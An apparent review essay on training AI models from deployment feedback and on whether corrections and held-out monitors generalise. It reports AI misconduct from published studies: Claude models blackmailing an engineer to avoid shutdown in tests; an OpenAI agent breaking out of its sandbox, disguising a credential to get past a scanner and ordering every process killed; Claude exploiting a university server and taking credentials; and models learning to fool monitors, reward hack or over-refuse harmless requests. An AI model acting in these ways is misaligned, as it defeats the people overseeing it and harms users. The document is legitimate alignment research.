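Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, but argue that real users make exploits harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas a programmer trying to finish a job is less forgiving. They reason that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward by definition means a better model. Each attempted exploit is in effect a bug report that Cursor can use to improve the training.

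This reasonably describes what happened with Composer, where Cursor found both faults and repaired the reward. ChatGPT's users also exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. But an exploit can serve as a bug report only if somebody notices it. The definition also applies only if the reward captures what users want, and Composer's faults arose because its reward did not.

The user whose reaction supplied the reward is often not the person who notices the problem. A programmer who receives a clarifying question from Composer may think it sensible, and cannot tell that Composer has begun asking such questions everywhere. The company sees that pattern only when it counts edits across many sessions. Similarly, Meta's users gave more hearts to the model that kept saying goodbye, but the researchers saw the problem.

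Users are most likely to notice a fault when they can check the result easily and need it soon, as with code that crashes. Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a user who sees an error has good reason to report it. But a security hole may cause no trouble for a year, and in the meantime the user moves on to the next feature and Cursor's measures may count the edit as a success.

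Advice about relationships or health is much harder to check. Anthropic reports that close to 0% of conversations about software had the potential to undermine a person's judgement, compared with about 9.5% of those about relationships and lifestyle. Someone who sends a message that Claude drafted may regret it when the other person replies, and that regret can lower their rating. Someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory has no comparable moment when they discover the mistake, and may be grateful to the model that confirmed it.

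Misbehaviour is also unlikely to be noticed when it happens out of the user's sight or affects only a few people. Someone given a false flight confirmation will find out by the time they reach the airport, but someone the assistant talked out of the trip may never learn that the booking tool failed. If the assistant does this only to people who tend to trust it, complaints from other users will not reveal the problem.

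Cursor expects its agents to take on longer jobs, with users returning every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues think that feedback will become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help when the result plainly works or plainly fails. It may help less when a shortcut is buried in thousands of lines of new code, because users have less reason to read the code if the program appears to work. If the agent has left behind a script that deletes files an hour after the session ends, a user may notice a missing file a week later and not connect it to a job they had already approved.

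## Whether correction reaches conduct that nobody graded

A user who never connects a missing file with the agent's script gives no feedback about it, so no grade penalizes the script. Training might still stop the agent from writing such scripts, because the same weights produce both the scripts and the visible deletions, and penalties for the deletions could change whatever causes both. The agent would then have become more careful in general, and its better record would reflect a real improvement.

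There are reasons to expect correction to reach conduct that nobody graded. An agent that holds back only when reviewers are looking has to keep track of what they can see, which seems harder to learn than respecting users' files. The effects of training can also spread well beyond its examples. Some models adopt a generally villainous character after training on bad behaviour, and good behaviour might spread in the same way. However, a rule such as "ask before running a delete command" is also easy to learn, and it satisfies reviewers without changing what the agent does through scripts. Simplicity doesn't settle the question, so researchers have trained models on some cases and tested them on others.

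### Training Claude not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic placed AI models in fictional dilemmas as agents pursuing a goal. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for training that would stop this.

They considered three causes. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, the capability training might have had bad side effects, or the safety training might not have covered such situations. They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, without the tools an agent uses. That had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but it did not carry over to agents. In the blackmail test, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the start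 of a dramatic story and to act as AIs in such stories usually do. It misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

To reduce misconduct, the researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the tests, in which an AI could advance its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a rival system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model avoided such means, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%, although every example showed the right action in a very similar case. Choosing the examples with Anthropic's usual reward model worked even less well. The researchers think the reward model, like Claude itself, had not learned well how an agent should behave in these situations.

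The researchers then changed how they produced the examples by giving the model an extra instruction while it wrote its answers, for example to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. With the instruction, the model more often explained why the unethical option was wrong instead of ignoring it. They removed the instruction before training so that the model would learn to reason this way without being told to. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

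A third set of examples, called "difficult advice", was much less like the tests. The user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The model has no goal of its own, and nobody threatens to shut it down. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, asks what went wrong when an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals instead.

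| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%.

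From the test results alone, a developer could choose between the last two models in the table only on cost. But Kutasov and colleagues also put models through an automated audit that covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on similar dilemmas had nearly eliminated misconduct on the tests but did not reduce it in the audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Written reasons may be merely more text for a grader to like, since a model can learn to write admirable reasons about blackmail without behaving better elsewhere. The audit let the researchers check whether that had happened.

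Anthropic's released models differ in the same direction. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the test, and the model's blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. This comparison is less informative than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on close copies of a test is risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it overall.

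They also trained models on documents about the constitution, written to resemble ordinary web pages, and on stories in which AIs behave admirably, though not in situations involving blackmail. In one experiment, training on a large collection of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table because they come from a different starting point. In separate experiments on a smaller model, training on documents about the constitution and good example conversations improved every measure in a lighter version of the audit, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

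However, that reinforcement learning was aimed at making the model harmless, whereas o3 became more responsive to its grader during capability training. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in tasks that encourage it.

### How far an improvement carries

The important quantity in these experiments is the gap between the improvement on cases like those in the training and the improvement elsewhere. We can express it as a ratio:

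carry-over = percentage fall in misconduct outside the training cases / percentage fall in misconduct on cases like them

In the earlier invented example, training on flags cut visible deletions from 80 to 8 per 100,000 turns, a fall of 90%. If a search of users' machines found that scripts had also fallen by 90%, from 20 to 2, the carry-over would be 1, and 10 faults would remain in total. If scripts had fallen by 45%, to 11, the carry-over would be 0.5, and 19 faults would remain. If scripts had not changed, the carry-over would be 0, and 28 faults would remain. The carry-over would be negative if the agent had started writing more scripts.

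The record of visible deletions is the same in all these cases. A developer still has good reason to believe that the carry-over is usually high if searches and audits of earlier models, trained in the same way, found that unseen conduct improved about as much as graded conduct.

An audit of the new model would provide further evidence of whether it really respects users' files. Suppose an agent that does has a 90% chance of passing a search for scripts, and an agent that only hides its deletions has a 20% chance. A pass would then multiply the odds that the model really respects users' files by 4.5.

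When Sonnet 4 was trained on similar dilemmas with reasons, its misconduct on the tests fell by about 95%, but its results on the audit improved little or not at all. For the model trained on advice, the blackmail test was outside the training cases, so the fall to 1% is evidence that the correction reached new situations. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because the researchers tried many versions of their training data and checked them on these tests. The audit also covers a limited set of faults. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out that Claude would take harmful action on its own in situations that all their tests missed.

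### Ten faults, and the trouble with a single test

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, looked at a wider range of faults. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work as researchers, proposing ways to train small open models, trying them out and improving on the results. Each team of agents tackled one of ten faults, such as deception, sycophancy or giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The agents saw scores on three to five tests of the fault. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated

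share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if even one test shows no improvement. They could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used open-ended audits, in which another model invented new scenarios and tried to draw out misconduct over several turns. The selected methods reduced this misconduct for almost every fault. These results support the view that correction usually reaches further than the cases it was based on.

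The results were very different when the agents could see only one test. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the test the team was trying to improve. On two other prompt injection tests, the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%, so the model got worse on one and hardly changed on the other.

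Chen and colleagues repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different test. All three teams improved on their own test, but their winning methods produced an average change of almost zero on the tests the teams had not seen. Some methods also scored well by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. These methods failed a separate check for excessive refusal, and the worst of them left a model that answered only 6% of harmless requests.

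Feedback training on deployment logs partly resembles both experiments. Logs contain much more varied requests than any test, which should help a correction to spread. But the same guidelines or monitor may apply one standard to all of them. Three of the scored jailbreak tests disguised harmful requests in different ways, so the agents had to find a method that resisted all three disguises. Training only on one monitor's flags puts no comparable pressure on the model to avoid bad behaviour that the monitor would miss.

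Higher test scores also seemed to bring smaller benefits after a certain point. On a scale where 10 is the worst conduct, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the audit for deception. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with a mid-ranked method and to 2.1 with the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two faults, so the levelling off may be partly chance. One method for reducing deception made a tiny overall gain on the tests but scored 8.1 in the audit, significantly worse than the untrained model.

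The agents sometimes did what the contractors in Texarkana had done. A monitor found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 proposed methods, and in ten of these the agents had written training data that copied the format of a test. None of those ten ranked near the top.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. It found about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap in an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. But this time Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the audit score itself, so the audit no longer measured carry-over. Anthropic also did not test whether any of these improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which new models routinely go through.

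### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's work on its long-running agent is closer to feedback training as developers practise it, because the faults came from real use. The model was designed to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. A limited group of staff then used it under monitoring. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed-off environment in which they run. This one often kept trying, and OpenAI found kinds of misconduct that its existing tests had missed.

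In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but under the contest's instructions they go on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner detected a login credential in the code and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces, which the program rejoined when it ran. It told the user what it was doing, and wrote in its reasoning that the purpose was to get round the scanner.

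OpenAI withdrew the model from staff and built tests from these failures. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it retrained the model for this skill, and the retrained model behaved well for longer. It also added a monitor that checks the session as a whole, because each step in a sequence like splitting the credential can look harmless. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI also gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done.

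OpenAI reports that improving the model on tests derived from incidents led to safer behaviour in production. This claim matters most for the rival view because it means the correction reached work outside the tests. But OpenAI did not publish the rate of misconduct in production before or after the retraining, the test scores, or the number of sessions. Without these, nobody else can calculate how much of the improvement carried over from the tests to production. OpenAI also introduced the new monitor and controls with the retrained model, so it would be hard to say how much each contributed.

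Before restoring access, OpenAI re-created a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model's commands had stopped responding, and it issued an order to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the order timed out before taking effect.

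The replay tested the monitoring, and it is good evidence that the new safeguards catch a higher share of these kinds of incidents. It was not designed to test whether the model had lost the tendency. If anything, it suggests that some of the tendency remained, since the safeguards still caught misconduct.

The clean record from the weeks after staff regained access has a similar limitation. It comes from the new monitors, which can also stop a session before it goes wrong, so it reflects both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges in a later post on measuring alignment that safeguards which block actions limit what it can learn about how a model would act without them.

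The later post gives some further support for tests built from known failures. In a recent study of one such test, OpenAI found that models with better scores also tended to behave better in production. Models that often reason about grading heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the test exaggerated their problem. The link between scores and production behaviour concerns how well the test ranks models, though, and a measure can rank models well until a developer trains on it, as Meta found with its predictor of hearts.

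### Forgotten instructions or stronger goals

The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for withdrawing the model and publishing a candid account, but argued that its fixes did not address the cause. In thezvi's view, the model breaks out of sandboxes because its drive to finish the task outweighs its instructions and what the user obviously wants. Better memory for instructions may make incidents rarer, and better monitors will catch more of them, but neither removes that drive. A more capable model with the same drive will find unanticipated ways around the safeguards.

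The replay showed that the safeguards catch more of the model's attempts at misconduct, but the blogger had hoped to read that the model now rarely makes them. The phrase "no serious circumvention" also suggests that there was some less serious circumvention. If such behaviour is common, it might be right to abandon the training run and start again, because further correction risks teaching the model to hide its misconduct. The blogger accepts that this standard looks unreasonably high at present.

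OpenAI does not say that it has removed the underlying cause, but it reports a larger improvement in production than one would expect if training had fixed only the particular incidents. The memory training also targeted a general weakness, and a model that keeps track of its instructions should behave better in situations that no test has covered. OpenAI also holds that no fixed set of tests can cover everything, so it begins with limited access and keeps the ability to pause.

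Forgetting could explain part of the GitHub case, in which the model followed the contest's instructions over those it had been given. The model may also have simply misunderstood its instructions, as in another incident that OpenAI has disclosed. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and turned off security alerts. Forgetting is a much less plausible explanation of the split credential, because the scanner had just blocked the model and the model wrote that it was evading the scanner.

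OpenAI could test whether the model forgets the restriction or its goal outweighs it by repeating the restriction just before the point in a session where the model had previously broken it. The reminder should stop most of the misconduct if the model had forgotten, but make little difference if the goal outweighs the restriction. In the second case, training the model to remember restrictions would not reduce this part of the problem.

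The concern about hiding also applies to this model, which openly announced what it was doing. Announcements make incidents easier to find, so training on the incidents that developers find could reduce the announcements more than the evasions. There is no evidence that this happened at OpenAI, and the company did not say that it penalised the model for its written reasoning. To check, OpenAI would need to count evasions by a method that does not rely on the model's description of its own actions.

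### Later Claude models on real websites

Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every Claude model released since Opus 4.5. In October 2026 it reported unintended actions by Claude models on live websites, most of them during internal tests. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of the actions as persistence, in which the model works around a restriction when it cannot finish the task as given.

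Claude Mythos Preview hit an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run its own commands there and complete the calculation. Claude Mythos 5 took working access credentials from a file that a local government's map sends to every browser, and used them to reach data that the public normally has to pay for. Anthropic believes these incidents had little real-world effect and considers them much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year.

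These incidents are not a fair test of the newer training, because nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without it, and the incidents were reported without a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Mythos Preview is also more capable than Sonnet 4, which might not have found the flaw in the server. But a model that will not blackmail an engineer can evidently still break into a university's computer to finish a calculation, so the correction did not reach everything a reasonable person would consider the same kind of fault.

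Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, drew a similar lesson in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affect what it does in only a few contexts. The success of the advice examples is compatible with this, because Kutasov and colleagues selected them after trying many alternatives that did less well. Lindsey's team now studies models' internal activity partly to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes and to predict how training will affect a model. If that succeeds, developers will be able to check whether a correction removed the cause of a fault without waiting for the fault to appear somewhere new.

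For now, developers often have to wait to find out whether correction has reached conduct that nobody graded. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The transcript suggests that it was making up sample content for a form, and its instructions had not forbidden it to submit forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. Haiku 4.5 was one of the two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, but none of those dilemmas involved anything like filling in a form.

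## Whether a check kept out of training stays independent

Anthropic took ten weeks to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police. To try to find such faults sooner, a developer can train on the verdicts of some monitors and keep others as held-out checks, whose results it never uses in training. This is also the usual reply to step 4 of the argument, which assumes that the later record comes from the same graders as before, or from similar ones.

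For the coding agent that deletes files, the developer might train on flags from a language model that reads the session logs, and keep a probe out of training. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, in this case for signs of deception. If the agent has only learned to avoid the language model's flags, the probe should still detect deception. But both monitors check the same agent, so training on one may change the agent in ways that also make the other less useful, an effect researchers call feedback spillover.

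### Six monitors and one small model

In 2026 Aether Research, an AI safety group, measured spillover in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers trained it to write short Python programs and scored each program on a test the model could see, so it could pass by writing the expected answer into the program. In runs where it didn't do this, it solved at most about 60% of the problems, so cheating could raise its score.

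The researchers then penalised answers that a monitor found suspicious. Leaving aside a small penalty for length, the reward was

r = T − λP

where T is 1 if the program passes and 0 otherwise, P is the monitor's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ at 1, a successful cheat earns 1 − P and an honest attempt earns about 0.6 − P on average. Honesty therefore pays only if the monitor rates cheating at least 0.4 points more suspicious than honest work.

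The researchers used six monitors. Four came from two language models, each reading either the answer alone or the answer and the chain of thought. Before training, the weaker model had an AUROC of 0.90 and the stronger one 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen cheat higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing would give 0.5. The other two monitors were probes that read the original model's activity as it processed the trained model's text, so they could get worse only if the text changed. In each run, the researchers trained against one monitor and tracked all six.

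### Lower suspicion and lost separation

A monitor can lose value in two ways. It may give cheating lower scores than before, so that less of it crosses the threshold for a flag. The researchers call such a monitor evaded. Or it may lose its ability to separate cheating from honest work, in which case they call it degraded. They measured separation as

d′ = (average suspicion of cheating − average suspicion of honest work) / standard deviation

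In the invented figures below, scores follow a bell curve around each average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the developer flags everything above 0.7.

| Monitor | Average score, cheating | Average score, honest work | d′ | Cheating flagged | Honest work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5 | 98% | 0.1% |
| Evaded | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5 | 16% | Almost none |
| Degraded | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 98% | 84% |
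| Evaded and degraded | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1% | Almost none |

The developer can restore the evaded monitor's original rates by lowering the threshold to 0.4, whereas no threshold would repair a degraded monitor. But to choose the new threshold, the developer needs some of the retrained model's answers and must already know which are cheats. Aether's researchers could identify the cheats by checking each program, but a developer working from deployment logs would have to use some other method, such as searching users' machines.

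Spillover was severe in one of Aether's runs. The researchers trained against the weaker language model while it monitored the chain of thought. When the stronger model monitored the chain of thought, its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, which corresponds to a fall in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. It still rated cheating as highly suspicious, but it also rated honest answers as more suspicious than before. The weaker monitors and both probes ended with a d′ of about zero.

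A monitor with an AUROC of 0.810 makes a poor held-out check. Suppose the developer accepts false alarms on 5% of honest answers, and the scores again follow bell curves of equal width. The monitor then catches 98% of cheating at a d′ of 3.75, but only 35% at 1.25. If an answer isn't flagged, the odds that it is honest rise by a factor of about 54 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

### Where strong monitors held

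Other results were more reassuring. The stronger language model was very hard to fool, even for a model trained against it, and training against it seemed to make most other monitors better at separating cheating from honest work. Held-out monitors also seemed to be evaded more often than degraded, so a new threshold might make many of them usable again.

Training against the weaker monitors did more damage, and seemed to degrade the probes. Training against a probe seemed to degrade all the language-model monitors, possibly more than it degraded the other probe. Most monitors also lost a little separation in runs with no penalty. Ordinary training can therefore reduce some of a check's value, even if the developer has kept the check completely out of it.

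These results come from one model in one coding environment, trained a few dozen times, and the margins of error are often wide. The researchers put little weight on the figure for any particular pair of monitors. They could not have predicted whether training on probes would help or harm the language-model monitors, or how training on those monitors would affect the probes. They conclude that a developer who relies on a held-out check should have evidence, or a theoretical reason to believe, that it will survive the training in question.

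Developers could look for damage to the monitors during training, since the monitors that degraded tended to do so gradually. But if developers keep adjusting the training until the held-out check improves, they are in effect training on it.

### Judges that had no part in the training

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied when penalties work. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems in an environment that let it replace the tests that scored it. Another language model judged the answers, and Qwen3-4B lost reward when the judge suspected cheating, but most runs still ended in cheating.

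For three of these runs, the researchers also gave the answers to three other judges that played no part in the training. The original judge's accuracy on cheating fell by 43%, and the held-out judges' accuracy fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. The margins of error are wide, but all three clearly got worse. The four judges came from different developers, but all were language models using the same prompt, so they may have shared weaknesses. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate.

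All four judges had performed about equally well on a test before training, so that test would not have told a developer which to use. The more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. The pattern of a judge's mistakes also mattered. The researchers simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random, which left the model no pattern to exploit. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points and a flag cost 3, while an honest attempt earned 0.5 points for working code and another 3 if it was correct, which happened about 35% of the time. The expected rewards were

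cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

By the same arithmetic, cheating becomes the better choice once the judge's accuracy drops below about 83%. A real judge can start well above that level and fall below it as the model learns where the judge makes mistakes.

Light penalties hardly reduced cheating. Heavier penalties reduced it more, but they also made satisfying the monitor a larger part of what the model was trained to do. When the monitor was a probe, heavier penalties were associated with larger shifts in the model's internal activity that lowered the probe's score. At the heaviest setting, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers. In runs with probes, discarding flagged answers from the training data instead of penalising them prevented the internal shifts, although some of these runs still learned to cheat.

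In one experiment, researchers built a probe from examples of the cheating they wanted to stop. The probe suppressed the cheating, including in new runs that used the training data in a different order. But in the new runs, the model's internal activity shifted away from what the probe detected about as much as it had with the less successful probes. A developer who looked only at the rate of cheating would have seen a success and missed that the probe was becoming less reliable.

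Wong and colleagues used these findings to improve the monitoring of two other tasks. In a medical chat, a model had learned to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses, and the improved monitors reduced this to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, a better judge cut invented facts by 86 percentage points, while the improved probe cut them by only 9. In both tasks the researchers knew which fault to look for, but developers often don't.

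### A probe that survived being used as a reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had more success with probes. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to invent fewer facts. One pair of probes located factual claims in the model's writing and estimated which were false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each suspect claim, and a second pair of probes scored its retractions and corrections. The rewards combined these scores with ratings for clarity and relevance.

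The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of that reduction, 35 points came from the model becoming more careful after the system inserted corrections into the unfinished text, and 13 points came from the corrections themselves. Only 10 points came from the model making fewer mistakes unaided, so a developer who removed the probes after training would lose most of the benefit.

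The probes seem to have kept working after training. During training, the probes that supplied the reward read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model. When Prasad and colleagues later ran them on the trained model's own activity, the probes identified good corrections about as well, though the comparison used only one training run. The probes that detected false claims never supplied a reward. After training, 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% to 61% of all false claims. The trained model made about as many claims as before, so it had not improved its record by making fewer claims.

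However, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the examples used to build the probes and also judged the final results. If it consistently labelled some kind of false claim as true, the probes would have been trained to repeat the error and the evaluation would have missed it. The researchers checked many of its labels by hand, which reduces this risk. They also say that more training might eventually lead the model to get round the probes.

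The two studies may differ partly because honesty was easier in one of them. A model that is unsure of a date can always retract it, but Qwen3-4B could solve only about 20% of its programming problems at the start. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems made cheating less common. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set. If difficulty does help explain the difference between the studies, a developer can reduce the pressure on its monitors by giving the model tasks it can do honestly.

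### Which monitors to train on

The case against training on monitors became prominent after OpenAI published *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* in March 2025. OpenAI had penalised a coding agent whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. The agent cheated less often and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor then missed almost all of the remaining cheating. OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong pressure to chains of thought. The monitor in this experiment could read the agent's reasoning but not its actions, which made cheating easier to hide than it would be under fuller monitoring.

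In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi turned the advice into a general rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on the techniques they use to inspect that process. Otherwise, thezvi argued, they would lose the ability to see what the model is doing when they most need it.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for a less strict rule, under which developers train on some measures of good behaviour and keep others for evaluation. The post quotes Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the penalty study, who sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internal activity. If one kind of probe stops working, another might still work, and Nanda thinks researchers should check this before ruling the method out.

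Bronson Schoen, also quoted there, replied that a held-out detector is essential. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check internal activity. After training on internal activity, there may be nothing left to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

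Some experiments support the less strict rule. The post describes a study by the research group FAR in which models trained against a lie detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies went on to lie more than 85% of the time. With a detector that caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. In an Anthropic experiment, a model trained to plant hidden flaws in code learned to get past a monitor of its output or its reasoning alone, but when both were monitored, it could not use its reasoning to do better.

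A developer could also follow thezvi's strict rule exactly and still make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training only on outputs can make reasoning less informative. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start making its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning also tends to lead to safe-looking outputs, so rewarding those outputs reinforces the reasoning as well.

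The less strict rule allows methods that sometimes produce real improvement, but it works only if the held-out check is different enough from the monitors used in training. The judges in the penalty study were not different enough. One advantage of probes is that a developer can build a new one after training from different data or a different part of the model. If training moves a model's plans out of its chain of thought altogether, a new monitor of the chain of thought will not find them.

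### Graders that saw too much

A developer can keep a check out of training only if it knows what its graders read. In 2026 OpenAI built a system to detect whether any grader had scored chains of thought, and ran it on past training. The company found that some graders had read the reasoning of several models it had already released, even though it had advised against this. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes.

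OpenAI investigated whether the accident had made the models harder to monitor. The grader's access to the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on its scores, and a standard measure of how much the models' reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found no effect on that measure. It concluded that the accident was unlikely to have done substantial harm.

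OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the conclusion. The reviewer estimates that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused, since a large effect would probably have shown up.

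The measurements could have missed a small effect. OpenAI compared the grader with one that could not see the reasoning. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access to the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. If slightly different instructions change 3% of verdicts, this comparison cannot rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1%. The whole training run may have involved ten trillion tokens, according to a guess in the review. One per cent of the affected 1.5% would then be 1.5 billion tokens, which is a lot of training by the standards of published experiments.

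Redwood Research gives an example of what the measurements could have missed. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one in 1,000 of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those. That would be about 15 episodes in every million, but over a long training run the model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish. Its reasoning would otherwise look the same, and would probably still give warning of a harmful action. The developer would mainly lose evidence about the model's aims. The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at about 3%.

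The review also notes that its assessment depends on trusting OpenAI, which did not disclose the scale of its training and in places gave conclusions without the evidence behind them. A reader who suspected the company of cherry-picking its evidence would not find the case convincing.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a separate error had already exposed the chain of thought in far fewer episodes for Opus 4.6, and inspecting 100 random episodes would probably have caught the larger error.

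In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for seemingly keeping its own models' chains of thought out of training. Redwood had heard that OpenAI staff were putting a lot of effort into this. The accident, which OpenAI had not yet disclosed, shows that good intentions and a good reputation were not enough to establish what the graders saw.

Feedback training gives developers more opportunities to make this mistake, because an agent's deployment log may contain both its chain of thought and its actions. If a monitor reads the whole log and the developer turns the monitor's alerts into rewards, the developer is training on the reasoning too, even if nobody chose to. The team that later cites the chain of thought as a held-out check may not have built the reward.

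## How to keep a record that can still be read

A developer that trains on its logs needs other evidence of how the new checkpoint behaves. The best-documented attempt to provide it is Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI made public in June 2026. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has it write new replies to past conversations, and graders check those replies for faults.

### Old conversations, new replies

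Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew conversations at random from recent ChatGPT use. They cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking followed fixed instructions to grade the replies for 20 kinds of fault, including hateful content, invented facts and lying about tools. After the release, the same grader scored a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compared the fault rates before and after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

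The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts about six weeks later, one day before any of them looked at the results. The new forecasts came after the release, but nobody could have fitted either set to the results.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction of 12 correctly (92%). Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made up of real requests that earlier models had handled badly, predicted 7 correctly (54%). The simulation's median error in the size of a rate was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In one success, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about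 its tools in 198 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 207, up from 65 for GPT-5.2.

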